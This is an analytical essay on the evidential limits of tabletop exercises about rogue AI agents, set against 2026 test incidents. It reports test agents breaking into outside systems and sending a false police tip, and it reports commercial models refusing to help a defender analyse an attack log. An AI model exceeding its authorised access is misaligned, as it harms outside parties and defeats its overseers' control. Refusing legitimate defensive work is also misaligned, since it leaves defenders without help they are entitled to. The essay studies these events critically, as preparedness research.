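People can check findings like these outside the exercise. If nobody in the room can name the person who may revoke an agent's credential, a manager can look for the name in the company's records afterward. Whether the gap exists does not depend on whether the scripted incident could happen.

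### An invented incident and an invented agent

A scenario's writer decides what goes wrong, when the players hear about it and what the agent does next. "Robot Insurgency" therefore can't provide evidence about whether real agents would take over factories, however many groups play it. AISI's evaluation produced evidence about agents because the actions in its 122 runs came from real models.

Parson accepts that exercises can suggest ideas, but rules out using them to predict events or test hypotheses. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, recommend wargames for studying rare events that are hard to observe, but also warn against using them for prediction. Tecott (2022), reviewing their article in *Article Review 157*, finds their warning too cautious. She argues that if a well-designed game can show why people made a choice, it should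 also help researchers estimate how likely people are to make that choice in similar conditions. Tecott has a point about the players, but her argument does not apply to an agent whose behaviour is scripted.

In many wargames, staff called adjudicators decide what happens after each move. Tecott warns that they often work quickly and out of sight, and sometimes push the game in the direction they want. Parson cites an extreme case in which Japanese naval officers rigged the games held before the battle of Midway and misled senior commanders into approving the operation.

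RAND's fixed script leaves no room for this kind of interference during play, but it also removes one source of realism. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that wargames resemble real decisions partly because players face the consequences of their own choices. Players in the "Day After" format do not, because its second turn is fixed in advance.

### Decisions without real stakes

Tecott considers it a leap to assume that players would behave like leaders whose decisions might kill millions of people. The problem also exists on a smaller scale, since a manager in an exercise can suspend the payments agent without facing angry suppliers on Monday. OpenAI's on-call staff, by contrast, had a real evaluation to protect when they advised against stopping a test run on 27 June.

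Players could be bolder in an exercise than they would be in reality because nothing is at stake, but they still bring some of their real interests with them. Parson describes experts who refuse to accept the premise of an exercise, withhold information, or argue for whatever would help them in their real jobs. An official who hopes for a larger budget might exaggerate how helpless her department would be. It is therefore hard to tell in which direction an exercise's results are wrong, or by how much.

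This problem affects answers about who has the authority to stop an agent less than it affects answers about whether that person would use that authority. Authority depends on contracts, rules and job descriptions, which don't change during an exercise.

### What designers leave out or put in

Players can surprise the designers with their ideas, but they are responding to a situation the designers chose. Parson notes that designers can also introduce bias through their choice of players and unintended hints. In "Robot Insurgency", the first turn raised the possibility of shutting down digital systems, so it is not surprising that all four groups went on to discuss shutdowns. Their doubts about whether the government could carry one out are more informative.

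A vivid exercise can also make people too confident in what they learned. Parson mentions a US Air Force wargame whose director concluded that the United States could use nuclear weapons on selected military targets and force concessions from the Soviet Union without starting a general nuclear war. Relying on one game for that conclusion would be reckless.

Parson replies that leaders already draw confident lessons from real crises, which are also a tiny sample. Organisers can at least repeat an exercise with different people and conditions. He puts most of his trust in a long, critical debriefing, in which players and designers ask whether an insight would hold outside the game. A two-hour session with two turns leaves little time for such a debriefing.

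According to *Parson*, he was more doubtful about using games to teach, because teaching assumes that the designers understand the essence of a problem better than the officials do. An exercise designed to convince officials that a loss of control is close would have the same weakness, since its designers would have written the conclusion into it.

### How much four runs can show

Attribution came up in all four runs of "Robot Insurgency". Suppose a share *q* of all comparable groups would raise an issue. If the runs are independent of one another, the chance that four groups out of four raise it is

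*q*^4

If a share *q* of all groups would raise an issue, the chance that four out of four raise it is *q*⁴, which is 5% when *q* is about 47%. The chance is smaller for any lower *q*, so 47% is the one-sided 95% lower bound on *q*. So even when all four groups raise an issue, about half of all groups might never mention it.

More runs narrow the range of plausible values for how often an issue comes up in a scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. If an issue came up in all ten runs of a scenario, the 95% lower confidence bound on its rate would be 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%. To raise that bound to 90%, the issue would have to come up in 29 out of 29 runs.

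| Runs in which an issue came up | Share of comparable groups that might raise it |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | At least 47% |
| 2 of 4 | 10% to 90% |
| 1 of 4 | 1% to 75% |
| 0 of 4 | At most 53% |
| 10 of 10 | At least 74% |

Every limit in the table is a one-sided 95% bound. Only one of the four groups in "Robot Insurgency" pointed out that the agents had probably compromised telecommunications, but up to three-quarters of similar groups might do so. An issue that none of the four mentioned could still occur to half of similar groups.

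The calculation counts groups rather than people because players in the same room hear one another, and one persuasive person can get everyone discussing a topic. "Robot Insurgency" had 50 players, and treating them as independent observations would raise the bound for a unanimous result to 94%.

Having only a few groups is less of a handicap when the aim is to discover problems. If only 20% of groups would notice a certain gap, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four groups will notice it, and an 89% chance with ten. A single group is enough to show that a gap exists if someone can then confirm it. A few runs provide much weaker support for ranking gaps by how often they came up.

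The results of the four runs were also probably not fully independent. All four used nearly the same script, and Smith and colleagues relied on RAND analysts who had watched the sessions to pick out the key issues. An analyst who heard a topic in the first run would be more likely to notice it in the second.

RAND also invited its players rather than drawing them at random. Smith and colleagues report that they added people recommended by those already invited, and chose dates when they were confident of getting at least ten players. People who recommend each other may share opinions, and those who accept may already worry about AI. The 47% therefore applies to groups recruited this way and cannot be converted into a figure for the people who would manage a real crisis.

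### Whether exercises improve later performance

Large emergencies are rare, so researchers can seldom compare a real response with the exercise that preceded it. One exception is the bombing of Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 staff. A week after that, they held an exercise in which hospitals received details of simulated patients in real time. Both exercises used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, which the services followed on the night of the bombing.

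For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They rated their own performance at 4.06, compared with 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the other 16 measures of the response differed significantly between the groups.

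The live exercise seems to have helped more than the tabletop exercise. Of the 28 respondents who had attended the live exercise, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their ability to respond. Of the 13 who had attended the tabletop exercise, 5 (38%) said the same about it. Eight people had attended both. Of the five who had attended only the tabletop exercise, two thought it had helped.

Skryabina and colleagues also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. Hospitals already knew how many patients to expect, so ambulance controllers did not have to phone around. Staff had fixed problems with the blood supply that the live exercise had exposed. This is a believable account of how practice helped, but the claim of "strong objective evidence" is overstated, because the survey collected staff opinions at least two and a half months after the attack and did not compare patient outcomes.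 The survey may also understate the benefit of the exercises, since people who had missed them worked beside colleagues who had attended.

An exercise can find a real weakness and still make no difference if nobody corrects it. In May 2016, Greater Manchester rehearsed a terrorist attack at a shopping centre, and the police officer in charge was overwhelmed by the number of tasks. Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* reports that the same thing happened after the Manchester Arena bombing a year later. The chair of the public inquiry called the 2016 exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan properly. In its response to the inquiry in 2022, Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises.

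Reviews of other exercises contain little evidence on actual performance. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 13 studies published since 2015 that met its criteria. It sorts their outcome measures with a version of the Kirkpatrick model, which ranks evaluations of training from participants' reactions up to results for the organisation.

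| What the studies measured | Number of studies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Participants' reactions | 10 |
| Learning, such as scores in a knowledge test | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Behaviour afterwards | 2 |
| Results for the organisation | 3 |

Only one of the 13 studies was a randomised trial, with 83 paramedic students. Four compared participants before and after an exercise, so they cannot rule out other reasons for improvement, such as taking the same test twice. Two studies looked at later behaviour. One concerned the Manchester bombing, and the other counted participants taking on jobs such as preparedness coordinator as a success.

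*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* reviewed 15 articles, ten of which described and evaluated a single exercise. The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* reports that nobody knows how well the usual ways of assessing exercises work. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, the United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but has little systematic data on which programmes work best.

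In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. This casts doubt on the main argument for exercises. Yet countries that had exercised together said this had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Exercises may help people work together even when they reveal few new problems, or participants may be poor judges of which gaps an exercise has missed.

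Prashanth and colleagues excluded cybersecurity exercises, which are closer to exercises on AI agents. Anwar and Liu tested a cybersecurity game on four graduate students, who said they would rather use it than the card game it was based on. The students scored so close to the maximum on a knowledge quiz that it could not show whether they had learned anything.

### Language models as players

In Anwar and Liu's game, language models play the student's teammates. Replacing every player with a model would allow many more runs, because models don't need to be scheduled. An earlier project that Anwar and Liu describe, AutoBnB, had teams of only models play a cybersecurity card game in which the defenders must uncover four hidden stages of an attack. The best type of team succeeded 36% of the time. Dice decide whether each move works, so the figure partly reflects luck, and it does not show whether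 people would have made the same moves.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) made that comparison with expert human players in a two-move military crisis game. The models and the people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The results also varied with the model and its instructions. How aggressive the models were and how many actions they chose depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state a team's decision.

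The simulated discussions contained little real interaction. This is a serious defect in a substitute for a tabletop exercise, because much of an exercise's value comes from players contradicting one another. The models also failed to reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and personal preferences. RAND sought players with varied experience because it expected them to notice different things, and a model that plays the Treasury official and the general in much the same way loses that benefit.

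These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate people better. Showing this would require a new comparison with people for each model and type of scenario. Without it, a large number of runs would give a precise estimate only of how models behave. If an issue came up in all of 1,000 simulated runs, the lower bound on how often it comes up would be 99.7%, but only for groups of models. Even that bound would be too high, because copies of one model can share the same blind spot.

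Models could still help to prepare an exercise. An organiser could have them play through a draft scenario twenty times to find injects that make no sense, or to collect unusual decisions that the facilitator should be ready for. The models would only need to produce useful suggestions, which the organiser could judge.

### The 2025 exercises and the 2026 incidents

In August 2026, IST wrote that its April and June 2025 exercises had shown that monitoring and response "lag well behind" the capabilities of AI models. The claim appears in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, its article rating the summer's test incidents.

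| | Exercises in 2025 | Test incidents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trouble | RAND: an unknown attacker, later revealed as rogue agents. IST: a possible loss of control at an AI company | Tests by AI developers and a government institute |
| First sign | RAND: 26 deaths. IST: ambiguous intelligence | Security alerts, or nothing until someone searched old records |
| Attribution | Unclear at first in RAND's scenario | Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had broken in |
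| Monitoring | Too weak, according to IST | Absent or too slow to stop the agents in time |
| AI as a defensive tool | Some of RAND's players wanted more of it | Commercial models refused to analyse the attack log |

The exercises were right about two important problems, identifying attackers and monitoring agents. RAND's players had emphasised how much a response depends on knowing who is behind an attack, and Hugging Face reported its intruder to the police without knowing that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Weak monitoring contributed to all the cyber test incidents. However, IST's wording is too strong. Whoever writes a scenario decides what the agent can do and what the monitoring detects, so the exercises can show only that players thought existing arrangements would fail.

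RAND's players considered China, terrorists and a rogue agent as possible culprits. A company testing its own product does not fit neatly into any of these categories. IST came closer by setting its exercise at an AI company, but its public accounts do not describe a safety test as the source of the trouble. The difference matters because the owner of a runaway test can end it and search its records as soon as someone connects the trouble to it.

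Exercises also tend to miss incidents that nobody notices, because a scenario normally opens with news that requires a decision, to give players something to discuss. Anthropic found an April break-in only when it searched its records in July, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for weeks. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI happened before the break-in, when staff saw a warning and let the test continue.

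Commercial models' refusal to help Hugging Face is perhaps the most instructive omission. The players in "Robot Insurgency" who wanted AI for cyber defence were concerned with how to keep developing it during an attack. RAND's report does not mention that a working tool might reject a defender's requests because its safety filter cannot tell them from an attacker's.

None of this makes the exercises failures, because RAND did not choose its scenario for being likely. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because its effects might be very large, although it was unclear what form it would take. But anyone who credits the exercises for the parts that came true should also count the parts that did not, such as the deaths in Los Angeles, the seized factories and the foreign interference in IST's exercise.

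After an incident, it is easy to remember only the exercises that predicted it. RAND had run nine AI scenarios by October 2025, and with that many, one is likely to resemble whatever happens next. A vague finding, such as that monitoring is inadequate, is also easy to confirm, because almost any surprising incident can be cited as evidence for it.

A finding that comes true is better evidence of an exercise's foresight if the finding was specific. A reader might initially think there is a 50% chance that an exercise had real foresight. If its finding is so vague that it would come true 95% of the time with foresight and 90% of the time without, seeing it come true should raise the reader's estimate only to 51%. If the finding is specific enough that those figures are 40% and 5%, the estimate should rise to 89%. "Monitoring will be too weak" is a vague finding. "A company's own test will break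 into another company, which will not know whom to call" would have been a specific one, but no published finding from the 2025 exercises was that specific.

### Designs that would give stronger evidence

Before each exercise, organisers could write down what they expect, including which gaps they think players will find. After a real incident, people who had no part in the exercise could score the whole list, including the predictions that were wrong. This would take almost no effort and would address much of the hindsight problem.

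A controlled comparison would take more work. Tecott describes running "treatment" and "control" games that differ in one respect, such as a piece of information the players receive. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer also promote experimental wargames in *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021), and observe that the "guild-like communities" around wargaming have often resisted advances in social science.

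RAND plans to run "Robot Insurgency" again, this time giving players rapid attribution. If it only compared these runs with the four from 2025, any difference might be due to the change in players or to what people have learned about AI agents since then. It would be better to recruit all the groups in the same period and randomly choose which ones get rapid attribution. The people who code the notes should not know which groups had it.

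Suppose fast attribution raised the share of groups that ask China for help from 40% to 80%. Organisers would need about 50 groups, half with fast attribution and half without, to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change. RAND had held 52 runs by October 2025, so a large organisation could realistically run that many if it concentrated on one scenario. A smaller effect would require many more groups.

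Organisers could also make the scripted agent more realistic by building the injects from AISI's and Anthropic's transcripts of agents that attacked outside systems, with sensitive details removed. Players would then face the kind of confusing evidence that staff had, such as an alert that looks like a harmless fault. Tecott advises researchers not to use wargames for questions that real data can answer. The incidents of 2026 now provide some data on agents, so exercises can concentrate on the people who have to respond.

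To find out whether exercises help, researchers would have to measure behavior rather than opinions. They could recruit forty companies that use payment agents and randomly assign half to hold a tabletop exercise now and the rest to hold theirs a year later. Six months after the first exercises, a tester would report a fake fault to each company on a Saturday, without warning, and time how long someone took to suspend a test copy of the agent. The trial would also show whether the companies had corrected the weaknesses they found. Greater Manchester Police had a year to correct the weaknesses it found and did not do so.
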